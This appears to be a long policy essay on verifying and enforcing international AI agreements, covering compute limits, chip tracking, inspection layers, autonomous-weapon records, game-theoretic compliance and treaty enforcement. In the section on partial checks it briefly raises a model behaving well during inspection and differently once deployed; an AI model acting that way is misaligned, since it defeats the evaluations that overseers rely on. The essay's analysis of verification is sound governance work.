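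Baker's more practical lesson is that governments could begin with a small inspection system for AI and expand it later, since every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors before it covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and American and Soviet inspectors practised on intermediate-range missiles before visiting the long-range ones that mattered more. The risk for AI is that governments might need a strong system before they have built one.

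In 1946 the United States proposed, in the Baruch Plan, that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The training limit that Scher and colleagues propose could arouse the same suspicion. Whichever country led when the treaty began would keep the best models, and its rivals could not legally catch up by training larger ones. Nearly every state joined the NPT even though it was openly unequal, but those states got access to civilian nuclear technology in return. Countries that trail in AI would probably expect something of similar value.

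## Checking whether states keep rules on AI

Nuclear inspectors did best with things they could count. A limit on large training runs has the same advantage, because exceeding it takes thousands of specialised chips, megawatts of electricity and a building to hold them. A rule that a person must approve each strike by an armed drone is much harder to check, because the drone looks the same whether or not an officer has to press a button before it fires. The difference lies in its software and in what its crew does during a strike.

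Inspectors could only partly check compliance with many proposed rules. If a treaty required companies to test each new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, inspectors could find the data centre and confirm that a test took place. They would also have to confirm that the company released the same model it tested, which is harder, and that the test would have revealed any dangerous abilities, which nobody can yet do reliably.

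### How many chips a large run needs

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, a hundred times the limit in the MIRI drafts. To estimate how many chips a violator would need, assume for illustration that each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, that training achieves 40% of that speed, and that the run lasts 100 days.

1. Each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day.
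2. Dividing 10²⁶ by that daily figure gives about 2.9 million chip-days, a chip-day being one chip working for one day.
3. Spread over 100 days, the run needs about 29,000 chips.

The assumed speed is close to that of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Nvidia's newer B200 does a little over twice as many operations a second at the same precision, so about 13,000 of them would be enough.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). At that rate, the forbidden run in the example would draw about 29 megawatts, roughly the average use of 24,000 American homes. That is a lot of electricity for one building, but the run would need only about one in every 700 of the world's frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million such chips.

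### Finding the chips

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of those chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Those would be enough for some 34 runs like the one in the example, though there is no reason to think one owner holds them all. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI has located data centres that house only about 15% of the world's chips, partly because it looked just for the largest sites.

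Satellites can usually pick out a data centre of 10,000 H100s or more if nobody is trying to hide it. The smaller a data centre is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building. This estimate rests on a single study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten warn that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection if a state deliberately concealed it.

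Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more cautious about satellites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they think a search for secret data centres might work if the treaty covers only very large sites, such as those with more than 50,000 chips. The 29,000 chips in the example fall between the two estimates, so a treaty could not safely depend on spotting the building.

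Scher and Thiergart would rather follow the chips from the factory. Fewer than twenty plants make the most advanced ones, and only three companies make the fast memory that goes with them. Inspectors could record each chip's serial number at the plant, count the chips again at the data centre, and watch the gates in between. The survey gives rough lead times for the main measures:

| Measure | What inspectors learn | Lead time | What the host reveals |
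|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips | Who says they own which chips, and where | Under 1 year | Size and location of its computing capacity |
| Counting chips on site | Whether the declared chips are there | Under 1 year | The inside of its data centres, but no code |
| Satellite images | Large buildings and power supplies | Under 1 year | Nothing beyond what is visible from above |
| Jointly watched gates | Whether chips enter or leave | Under 2 years | Deliveries and movements |
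| Location signals | Roughly where each chip is | 2–4 years | A general location |
| Tamper-evident chips | Whether anyone has interfered with a chip | 1–5 years | Depends on the design |

Location signals work by timing. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second of the message being sent, the chip must be less than 150 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows down the area. The method fails if someone extracts the key, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips protect it well enough against a determined state.

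The table shows that checks can start sooner if states give inspectors more access. Inspectors who are allowed to walk through a government's data centres could start within a year using clipboards and cameras, while checks without that access have to wait for hardware that can report remotely.

Waiting also makes the search harder. Once inspectors track every new chip, they only need to look for those made before the treaty began. Each year without tracking adds millions of chips to that older stock.

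### Knowing what the chips are doing

After locating a data centre, inspectors still have to find out what it is computing. The fullest account of how they might do so is Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, whose lead author also wrote the 2023 study of nuclear inspection. They drew on 18 interviews with experts and considered rules on work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Inspectors would have to establish four things:

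- the developer really did the computing that it declared;
- that work obeyed the rules;
- the declared data centres did no other large-scale work;
- no undeclared data centres were large enough to matter.

A state that wants to cheat can choose the weakest of these four points, so even excellent checks on declared work are of little use if a second data centre goes unnoticed. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Any one of them, if fully developed, could cover all four points, and using several together would compensate for mistakes in each.

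| Layer | What it observes | How ready it is | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code and data that each chip handles | Early versions exist; probably too weak against a state, and better ones may need new chips | The model, code and data, unless the chip releases only a verdict |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Needs design and testing; some versions could fit existing chips | Traffic that may include parts of the model |
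| Sensors outside the chips | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Needs research and secure computers for checking records | Little from the readings; much more if inspectors repeat the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Could start soon | Whatever employees report |
| Interviews with staff | What employees say when asked | Could start soon | Trade secrets, if questions stray |
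| National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer networks | Already in use | The target has no control over what leaks |

The sensors show how inspectors could account for computing much as they account for uranium. A data centre with 29,000 chips can supply 2.9 million chip-days in 100 days. If inspectors confirm that legal work used 2.8 million, only 100,000 are unaccounted for, about 3% of what the forbidden run needs. But 100,000 chip-days would cover three runs at the MIRI limit of 10²⁴. A strict limit therefore needs far more exact accounts than a loose one, because ordinary measurement errors could hide a serious breach.

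Inspectors could check the declared work by repeating parts of it. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data and code used in between. Inspectors would rerun a random sample of these intervals and see whether they got roughly the same result. If 1% of the records were false and each check reliably exposed a false one, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. This method is fairly economical, but dishonest developers may be able to produce records that pass without having done the work, so inspectors would also need other tests.

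Repeating the work also requires access to the developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating it on a small, separate group of computers. The inspecting side would supply and guard the computers so it could trust the result. The host would control every connection out of the room that holds them, so only the result could leave. Such a room would serve the same purpose as the covers over warheads in New START inspections. No two rival governments have built one for AI.

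Network taps could reduce how much information inspectors receive. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose a design that would give inspectors only hashes, short digital fingerprints of the data entering and leaving a data centre. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

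Security features inside the chips would give the clearest view. Some chips already offer Confidential Computing, which lets two parties agree on a program, run it on encrypted data that neither can otherwise read, and receive a signed result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried using it with Anthropic for confidential safety tests. But the same chip would have to run the program and certify the result, and such features have a poor security record. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of this technology in 2024. If a flaw is in the hardware, the owner may have to replace the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion.

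Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler precaution that needs no access to code. Engineers would divide a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones outside. The slow links could carry the text of a chatbot's answers, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Cameras and inspections could show whether anyone had changed the cables. However, the limit would also hinder lawful AI services that handle images or video, and it would lose its value if developers learned to train with less communication, as they are already doing. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections.

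Employees are a much cheaper source of evidence. A project with 29,000 chips needs engineers, technicians, buyers and managers, any of whom might talk. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology and can reveal nearly any kind of breach, including an undeclared data centre. Their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal or frightened those people are, and an authoritarian state can make talking very dangerous. Baker and colleagues therefore expect these programmes to offer some assurance early on, while engineers work on the technical layers of verification.

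### Which hardware is ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 measures for controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. Some measures appear at more than one level because a basic version may exist years before one that can withstand a hostile government.

- **Usable now:** on-site inspections, cloud companies' billing records, rough power monitoring and export controls.
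- **Near-term:** chip registries, location signals and identity checks on cloud customers, which need engineering but no fundamental research.
- **Needing research:** tamper-resistant counters inside chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and remote off-switches.
- **Speculative:** chips that begin a large run only after several governments have signed their approval.

Ansari concludes that the measures a treaty most needs are also the least mature. This is true of counters and proofs of training, which could confirm compliance without exposing the work. But Ansari also rates physical inspection, power monitoring and chip registries as strong fits for a treaty, and all three are usable now or soon, so the conclusion somewhat overstates the problem. These three measures are intrusive or imprecise, as nuclear inspection was at the start. The ratings are one researcher's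 judgement based on published work, so secret programmes may have got further.

Software that analyses power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cloud systems whose operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who want to fool it. Ansari also found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other heavy computing for AI training. Without that error rate, a government could not tell how seriously to take an alarm at a rival's weather-forecasting centre.

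Counters inside chips could take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread through the world's data centres. Work that began today would therefore finish between 2032 and 2034, or later if there were delays. Governments can insist on such features because there are few chip-makers, but Ansari thinks this advantage may end between about 2032 and 2036, as China and others build their own advanced plants. Those dates leave little time to spare, though they are guesses about industrial policy and could be wrong by several years in either direction.

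Scher and Thiergart suggest a quicker route, which is to put a separate secure processor beside each existing chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. They estimate that engineers could design and test a version within two years and install it during a third. Ansari reports that the processor's designers are confident some version would work but expect high physical security to take several years. A quick version might be good enough to catch a company breaking the rules, but not a government with its own laboratories.

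Governance hardware might not have to stop a government from interfering with AI chips. Ansari argues that it should aim to be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, meaning that interference leaves marks an inspector can find later. The IAEA's seals work the same way. A state could break one with pliers but could not easily explain the broken seal. Aiming for tamper evidence considerably lowers the technical demands for AI chips, as long as inspectors can keep returning to check them.

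### How better methods erode a compute limit

A limit of 10²⁶ operations stays fixed while developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose, again for illustration, that training methods become three times as efficient each year. After two years, a model that would have taken 10²⁶ operations at the start would take only a ninth as many, about 1.1 × 10²⁵. On the earlier assumptions, about 3,200 chips could train it in 100 days.

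That run would no longer break the treaty, even though it would produce a model as capable as the one the treaty was meant to prevent. If the parties lowered the limit to match, inspectors would have to find a site that draws about three megawatts, well below the size that satellites can reliably recognise. One of the four data centres that the program missed drew 3.2 megawatts. After four years of the same progress, about 360 chips would be enough to train such a model, and faster chips would reduce the number further.

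The MIRI limit starts much closer to that point. A training run at that limit, 10²⁴ operations, needs only about 290 chips for 100 days, even with today's methods. Inspectors would have almost no chance of finding a hidden site that small from above, so the agreement would depend on tracking chips almost perfectly from the start.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a lower limit makes hidden sites much harder to find but does less harm to other checks, and they expect verification to fail first in the search for hidden chips. Inspectors can watch a chip in a monitored data centre whether the limit is high or low. They can also follow new chips from the factory, whatever their number, though a lower limit makes smaller thefts more worrying.

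Training compute also misses some sources of ability. Adapting an existing model usually takes less than 1% of the computation used to train the original, and a model can often solve harder problems if it does more computing for each answer. The MIRI draft partly addresses this with a separate limit on post-training, but no fixed limit on training operations can cover every source of ability.

Baker and colleagues accept that a fixed compute limit probably cannot hold forever. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. If governments needed more time, they could restrict chip production, and perhaps the large experiments that lead to better methods. This is a sensible use of a compute limit, but a more modest aim than permanently preventing superintelligence. A government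 that doubts any defence would be enough will want the harsher restrictions from the start.

### What inspectors can check in an autonomous weapon

Counting chips would not reveal most autonomous weapons. Software that recognises a tank can be small, and Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. Fujimoto and Benz offer a more hopeful hypothesis for researchers to test. They suggest that computing power may be a better indicator of danger in military systems than in general-purpose AI, so states could limit it in military systems alone. Their hypothesis seems more plausible for a system that plans a whole campaign than for the tiny quadcopters that worry Russell.

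A rule on human control also has to define control. The Geneva expert group's December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and suggested limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. A commander might meet that standard by sending a drone to attack armoured vehicles in one valley for two hours, without approving each strike.

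Governments read such wording differently. During the September 2026 session, Turkey's delegate said that references to control "should not be read as requiring constant direct human control", according to a United Nations transcript. An inspector who saw a drone strike a target without a fresh order could not conclude from that alone that anyone had broken the rule. Even a treaty that plainly required approval for every strike would be hard to check, because an army could show inspectors one version of the software and install another afterwards.

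Inspectors could learn more from the records that a careful army keeps anyway.

A **legal review** should show that lawyers examined a weapon before its use, along with any conditions they attached. The GGE on LAWS draft also called for a new review when a change significantly affected how the weapon chose and attacked targets. An outsider could check that the reviews exist and that their dates match the software versions in service. Judging their quality would require technical details, which armies rarely share. The draft encouraged states to exchange their practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

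**Test records** can show how often a weapon made mistakes and in what conditions. In September one delegation wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat, according to a United Nations transcript. If the drone that mistook a bus for a troop carrier had made the same mistake in earlier tests, the records would help show what the colonel knew or should have known. But an enemy could also use them to learn how to confuse the drone, so armies may be less willing to hand over test records than any other evidence.

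**Logs** can preserve what the sensors recorded, how the software classified it, and who approved the attack. According to United Nations transcripts, several delegations wanted the September text to refer to traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its result. Good logs would make a rule on human approval at least partly checkable. If an officer approved 80 targets in an hour, an investigator could work out that each got 45 seconds on average, and might reasonably ask whether anyone exercised judgement. But the log would record only that the officer pressed the button, so the investigator could not tell from it what the officer understood.

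**Incident investigations** bring this evidence together after something has gone wrong. The draft required states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting possible violations. But a state can keep the findings of an internal investigation secret, as the United States still does with its investigation of the Minab strike.

The December draft provided for no outside inspectors, so all four kinds of record would remain with the state whose conduct was in question. Hashes might help, as they would in data centres. An army could give a neutral body a hash of each day's logs and keep the logs. If an investigation later needed a log, it could check the log against the hash and detect any change. This would protect military secrets fairly well, but it would not prove that the log was accurate in the first place or that the army had logged every flight.

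Records like these are therefore better at exposing carelessness than deliberate cheating. They could help a government that wants its own forces to obey the rule, and courts and allies could examine them. But before a war, a rival could not tell from them whether a thousand drones in a warehouse would wait for human approval.

### Whether partial checks can add up

Fujimoto and Benz stress that AI has no equivalent of the agreed physical measurements used in nuclear inspection. They would like states to negotiate access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), code, training data and logs. But inspectors would still need an agreed definition of a forbidden ability and a computing system that every party trusted to test for it, and neither exists. A model might also behave well during inspection and differently once an army deploys it.

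They compare the problem to that of germ weapons, where inspections failed because many governments and companies do the work and research skills are widespread. Their argument is strongest against rules about what a model can or will do, such as most of the Beijing red lines. It is much weaker against a limit on training, because serial numbers, power readings and chip-days are physical measurements that American and Chinese engineers could agree on without agreeing on what makes a model dangerous. The limit is still a crude stand-in for danger, as launchers were for warheads in the SALT agreements.

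Because no single test is decisive, the usual approach is to combine several imperfect ones. If six checks each had a 30% chance of detecting a forbidden run and failed independently, the chance that all six would miss it would be 0.7⁶, or about 12%, so together they would catch it about 88% of the time. Few governments would risk a secret project at those odds unless they expected the consequences of being caught to be mild.

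That calculation depends on the layers being independent. Baker and colleagues describe them as largely so, since a flaw in a chip does not make an engineer less likely to reveal cheating. But a state that has decided to cheat will try to evade all the layers at once, and a single well-hidden site could defeat most of them. The problem is worse for autonomous weapons, because the reviews, test records and logs all come from the same army.

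Combining checks also produces more false alarms. If each of the six had a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an innocent state in a given year, the chance of at least one false accusation would be about 26%. Requiring two checks to agree before raising an alarm would cut that to about 3%, but it would also cut the chance of catching a real violation from 88% to 58%. These percentages are all illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. It would be better to treat a single alarm as grounds for questions and a closer inspection, and to accuse the state only if that inspection confirms a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with requests for clarification, then moving on to focused investigations and more intrusive checks. This would work only if the suspected state let the inspectors back in.

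## Why states comply, and what can be done when one does not

Nobody can order a government under suspicion to let inspectors back in, but it will do so if it expects refusal to do it more harm than whatever they may find. The economist Scott Barrett calls treaties that work under these conditions self-enforcing. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, he explains that nobody can force a country to join such a treaty and that a member can withdraw. The treaty lasts only while each party prefers keeping it to breaking it, given what the others will do in response.

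Game theorists study this problem with repeated games, models in which the same players face the same choice again and again. These are crude models of a treaty, but they show how the temptation to cheat, the delay before discovery and a government's patience interact.

### Restraint as a repeated game

Suppose two states have promised not to train AI models above a certain size. In each period, each state either keeps the promise or breaks it. Its payoff is:

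- **T** (temptation) if it cheats while the other state keeps the promise;
- **R** (reward) if both keep it;
- **P** (punishment) if both break it.

A state gains most when it cheats and the other keeps the promise (T), less when both keep it (R), and still less when both cheat (P). It does worst when it keeps the promise and the other cheats. If the game lasted only one round, each state would therefore do better by cheating, whatever the other did.

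Repetition changes this because a state can respond to what the other did earlier. Suppose each state keeps its promise until it catches the other cheating, and then never restrains itself again. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives a payoff one period away, relative to the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9, the later payoff counts for 90% as much. Let k be the number of periods before the other side detects cheating.

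1. Keeping the promise forever is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−δ).
2. Cheating brings T for k periods and P in every period after that, which adds up to [T(1−δ^k) + Pδ^k]/(1−δ).
3. Restraint is at least as good as cheating if R ≥ T(1−δ^k) + Pδ^k.
4. Rearranging this gives δ^k ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

The top of the fraction is what a state gains in each period of undetected cheating. The bottom is how much its payoff falls once the other side finds out. With R=3 and P=1, restraint holds only if δ is at least as high as these values:

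| Temptation | Discovery after 1 period | Discovery after 4 periods |
|---|---|---|
| T = 5 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| T = 20 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

For a government with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 that could gain 20 in each period it cheats undetected, keeping the promise is worth 30. Cheating is worth 29 if the other side notices after one period, so the government is slightly better off complying. If detection takes four periods, cheating is worth about 75.

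A δ of 0.97 is hard to reach. If periods are years, and a president sees a 10% chance each year that the treaty will collapse for an unrelated reason, δ cannot be higher than 0.9 even if the president is perfectly patient. Faster detection or a harsher penalty would lower the required δ. In the hardest case in the table, a sanction that cut the cheat's payoff after discovery from 1 to −20 would lower it from 0.97 to 0.81.

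### Why breakout is different

A penalty works only if the cheating state is still vulnerable to it. A state that achieves breakout, meaning it gains a decisive forbidden capability before other parties can respond, may not fall back to P at all. If it still gets at least R after discovery, the fraction in the condition is 1 or more, and no δ below 1 is high enough. The threat of later punishment then cannot deter the government, however patient it is, so other parties have to stop it before it achieves breakout.

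Other states might have very little time to respond. On the earlier assumptions, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.9 million chip-days on Nvidia's H100s. A state that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 such chips could finish in 29 days. With a million chips it would need about three days, assuming, optimistically, that it could use them all equally well. MIRI's *Tentative Draft* gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. One run of that size would not necessarily produce a decisive capability, but ordinary diplomatic deadlines are badly suited to violations that can be completed this quickly.

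Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give less warning of a violation because it leaves existing chips running in monitored buildings, so that people can go on using today's AI. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others ample time to intervene. They think good verification and political will can make up for the shorter warning. This is probably the riskiest compromise in their plan, though it would be much harder to win support for a treaty that also took away everyone's existing AI.

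Beliefs about T matter as much as the number of chips. If superintelligence would destroy the country that built it, T is lower than R, and restraint is the better choice at any δ. Governments that share MIRI's view of the danger would need little enforcement among themselves, though each would still want to know that the others shared it. But a government that expects to control the system will think T is enormous. Evidence about whether anyone can control such a system could therefore improve compliance more than adding sanctions would.

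### Where the model misleads

The condition does not include the loss a state suffers when it keeps its promise and its rival cheats. Yet governments often fear this loss most, and the fear may stop them from joining a treaty that both sides would keep.

The model also assumes that nobody makes a false accusation. In the earlier illustration, six imperfect checks had a 26% chance each year of producing a false alarm about an innocent state. If one false alarm permanently ended the treaty, the treaty would have about a 40% chance of lasting three years. In practice, states have to forgive some apparent breaches, which makes a treaty more durable but also makes cheating easier.

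Discovering a violation only begins the response. The IAEA detected North Korea's false declaration thirteen years before the country tested a bomb. For deterrence, k should be measured up to the point when a penalty hurts the violator, which in North Korea's case did not come in time.

Permanent punishment may not be believable either. Once both states have abandoned the treaty, each gets P, although both would get R if they started again. A state that cheats will not take the threat very seriously if it expects the other side to realize this. Real governments are also more complicated than the players in this model. A company might break the limit without its government's knowledge, and a new president might see the payoffs differently.

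### When a state may stop keeping its side

In the model, the injured state responds by breaking the same rule, which international law often allows. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a two-party treaty may suspend or end it if the other party commits a material breach, which means rejecting the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose.

For treaties with more parties, the others can suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement. A state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes everyone's position, a rule that suits arms control well, because a country can hardly be expected to stay disarmed while a rival secretly rearms. The Convention normally requires three months' notice but makes an exception for special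 urgency. (The United States has never ratified the Convention, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law.)

Under Article 60(5), a state may not respond to another party's breach of a humanitarian treaty by suspending the provisions that protect people, in particular bans on reprisals. If one army murders its prisoners, the other must still feed and shelter the prisoners it holds, who did not commit the crime.

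The Second World War shows what the rule is meant to prevent. After the raid on Dieppe in August 1942, Germany tied the hands of captured Allied soldiers in response to British orders to bind German prisoners. Britain and Canada then shackled German prisoners, and Germany shackled more Allied ones, so retaliation mainly increased the number of men in shackles. The 1929 convention on prisoners of war already banned such reprisals. Britain and Canada stopped that December, but Germany continued for almost another year.

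Under a treaty on the Geneva model, states cannot make their own humane conduct conditional on the enemy's. The treaty therefore cannot rely on the threat that sustains cooperation in a repeated game, which is that one side will stop complying if the other does. This is a serious loss, because Morrow found that the laws of war work largely through reciprocity. States can still respond to violations in lawful ways, such as by restricting trade.

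The proposed AI rules would fall on different sides of this line. A ban on weapons that choose victims by ethnicity plainly protects people, so a state attacked with such weapons could not lawfully use them in return. A limit on training compute is ordinary arms control, so a party could suspend it after a major breach. Lawyers could argue either way about a ban on possessing autonomous weapons. Separate treaties would be simpler than one AI Geneva Convention, in which negotiators would need to list the articles that parties may suspend.

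### Unequal powers and outsiders

The model assumes two identical states, but the United States and China differ. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A gap in computing power would also affect how quickly each side could break out of a treaty.

Suppose the United States had ten times as much computing power as China. A forbidden run that took 30 days in the United States would take 300 in China, so the United States would have much longer to notice and respond to a Chinese breach than China would have to respond to an American one. China would therefore have good reason to ask for more than equal treatment, such as permanent inspectors in American data centres or a cap on the number of chips the United States may keep.

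Sharing the benefits of AI would also help. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) describes a hypothetical International Artificial Intelligence Agency built on the IAEA's bargain, in which states get civilian technology in return for a commitment to peaceful use. In the game, such a bargain raises R. With T=5, P=1 and discovery after four periods, raising R from 3 to 4 lowers the required δ from 0.84 to 0.71. The leading country could offer medical or scientific AI as a remote service, which would let others share the benefits without getting the model.

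States outside the treaty create a different problem, because they could catch up while its members pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing to stop other countries, the next one would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give outsiders a head start. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B both took more computation to train than MIRI's limit allows, so an outsider could start from a model that no party could lawfully train. A treaty could stop its parties from publishing more such models, but it could not recall copies already downloaded. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, China's membership might slow outsiders more than any sanction could.

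To go further, an outsider would still need chips and a data centre to house them. Finke, citing Epoch AI, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt site will take twelve. If the parties fail to block the chips, they may have only months to act once building begins.

### Whether enforcement clauses help

The game suggests that a treaty without consequences for breaking it should achieve little. In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published a review of the evidence on treaties covering the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. They collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties between more than two countries and combined the results of the 82 better ones. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and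 Hoffman, summarises the review for policymakers.

The original studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and trade, so the team converted their results to Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty.

Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. In the other five fields, the team found no measurable effect overall, and some treaties appeared to have made things worse. Among treaties in those five fields, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were associated with better results, while complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also seemed to do better, though the evidence was only suggestive.

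Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement, but the evidence does not quite support that. Combining Z-statistics helps to show whether treaties have any effect, but is a poor guide to how much they achieve. A Z-statistic partly reflects the amount of data, so a tiny effect measured in thousands of cases can have a higher Z-statistic than a large effect measured in twenty.

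States also choose which treaties to join. A government may accept a sanctions clause because it already intends to comply, so its compliance does not show that the clause worked. Political scientists have argued about this for decades. PoliSciData's *New View on Treaty Effects* describes an analysis that found that treaties both attract states that are likely to comply and constrain them.

Hoffman's team found the most harmful effects for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, but other research found a small gain in measles vaccination after states ratified it. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a study of child deaths and vaccination, cites that research and notes that findings on human rights treaties vary with the treaty and the method.

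The finding on oversight is not a good reason to drop inspectors from an AI treaty. Oversight can mean a committee that reads reports or a team that measures a missile, which are very different. Sanctions also need evidence, which inspectors are often best placed to provide. But the study does give negotiators good reason to worry about treaties that require only reporting, as several of the AI proposals do.

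Researchers found larger effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may themselves change how governments behave. Governments may also sign treaties when they have already decided to change.

### The ozone treaty's trade ban

Environmental treaties did poorly in Hoffman's review, but the Montreal Protocol of 1987 is among the most successful treaties of any kind. It phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and every UN member has joined it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, attributes much of this success to a trade restriction that, by his account, the parties never had to impose.

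*Article 4* of the Montreal Protocol, published by UNEP, required parties to ban imports of the main ozone-destroying chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. Parties could exempt a non-party that submitted data and that a meeting of the parties found to be in full compliance. A country outside the treaty therefore faced losing both suppliers and customers, and each new member made staying out more expensive.

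The parties to the Montreal Protocol also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. Experts judged this impractical. An AI treaty would face the same problem, because customs officers can recognise a crate of chips but cannot tell whether a forbidden model helped to design a drug or a car.

The Montreal Protocol used money as well as threats to get states to comply. It gave poorer countries more time, and by July 2007 richer countries had paid $2.27 billion into a fund to cover the poorer countries' costs. UNEP's *Annex V* lists the possible responses to a breach, starting with technical and financial assistance, then cautions, then suspension of rights under the treaty.

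Governments are more likely to report their own breaches when the first response is help. In 1995 Russia announced that it could not stop making CFCs on time. The other parties restricted its exports of the chemicals, and foreign donors helped pay to close its factories, which stopped production in 2000. More recently, UNEP's *List of implementation committee recommendations* records that Israel reported its own breach of the 2024 limit on a related group of chemicals and was preparing a plan to return to compliance.

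Some producers have cheated on the Montreal Protocol too. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, and later work traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell substantially after the findings became public and the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers. The gas had drifted across borders to instruments that the producers did not control, but AI training leaves no such trace.

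Barrett concedes that conditions for an ozone treaty were unusually favourable. Ozone loss harmed every country, substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were well placed to sell the replacements. None of this is clearly true of frontier AI. A company that stops training larger models has no obvious substitute to sell, and governments still disagree about the harm.

### What makes a threat credible

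Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much in one period would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next. But each country had to agree to its own next limit, so a violator could insist on a generous one. It could also miss the target again. Barrett objects that the violator had to punish itself. MIRI's *Tentative Draft* has a similar weakness. It lets the treaty's council order a state to give up AI hardware, but a state willing to break the training limit would probably refuse.

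The World Trade Organization lets the injured country impose the penalty instead. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the organisation's judges found them illegal. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, which had decided the 2000 presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the European ones were due to start.

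Such retaliation would have hurt Europe slightly, because its shoppers would have paid more for orange juice, although Barrett thinks it hurts only the target. The small cost to Europe made the threat easy to believe. Barrett also warns that severe penalties tend to be less credible, and that countries facing them may demand weaker rules before they join. An AI treaty's threat to cut off all trade with a violator would be hard to believe, because few governments would do that to China or the United States.

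### The available responses

Governments have a fairly long list of responses to a breach, besides prosecuting any executives they can reach. The ratings here are rough judgements from past cases:

| Response | Speed | Cost to those who respond | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Days, once the evidence is ready | Low, unless it exposes spies | The accused denies everything |
| Suspension of treaty rights | Weeks to years | Low | The violator stops cooperating |
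| Trade measures | Months or years to hurt | Lost trade and higher prices | Retaliation and harm to civilians |
| Chip export controls | Immediate for new chips, slow overall | Lost sales for chip companies | Smuggling, and a rival chip industry |
| Security Council referral | Days if the permanent members agree | Low until sanctions begin | A veto |
| Mutual shut-off of chips | Possibly minutes | Useful AI may stop too | Blackmail, hacking or a false alarm |
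| Sabotage or force | Hours, after long preparation | Lives and money | War |

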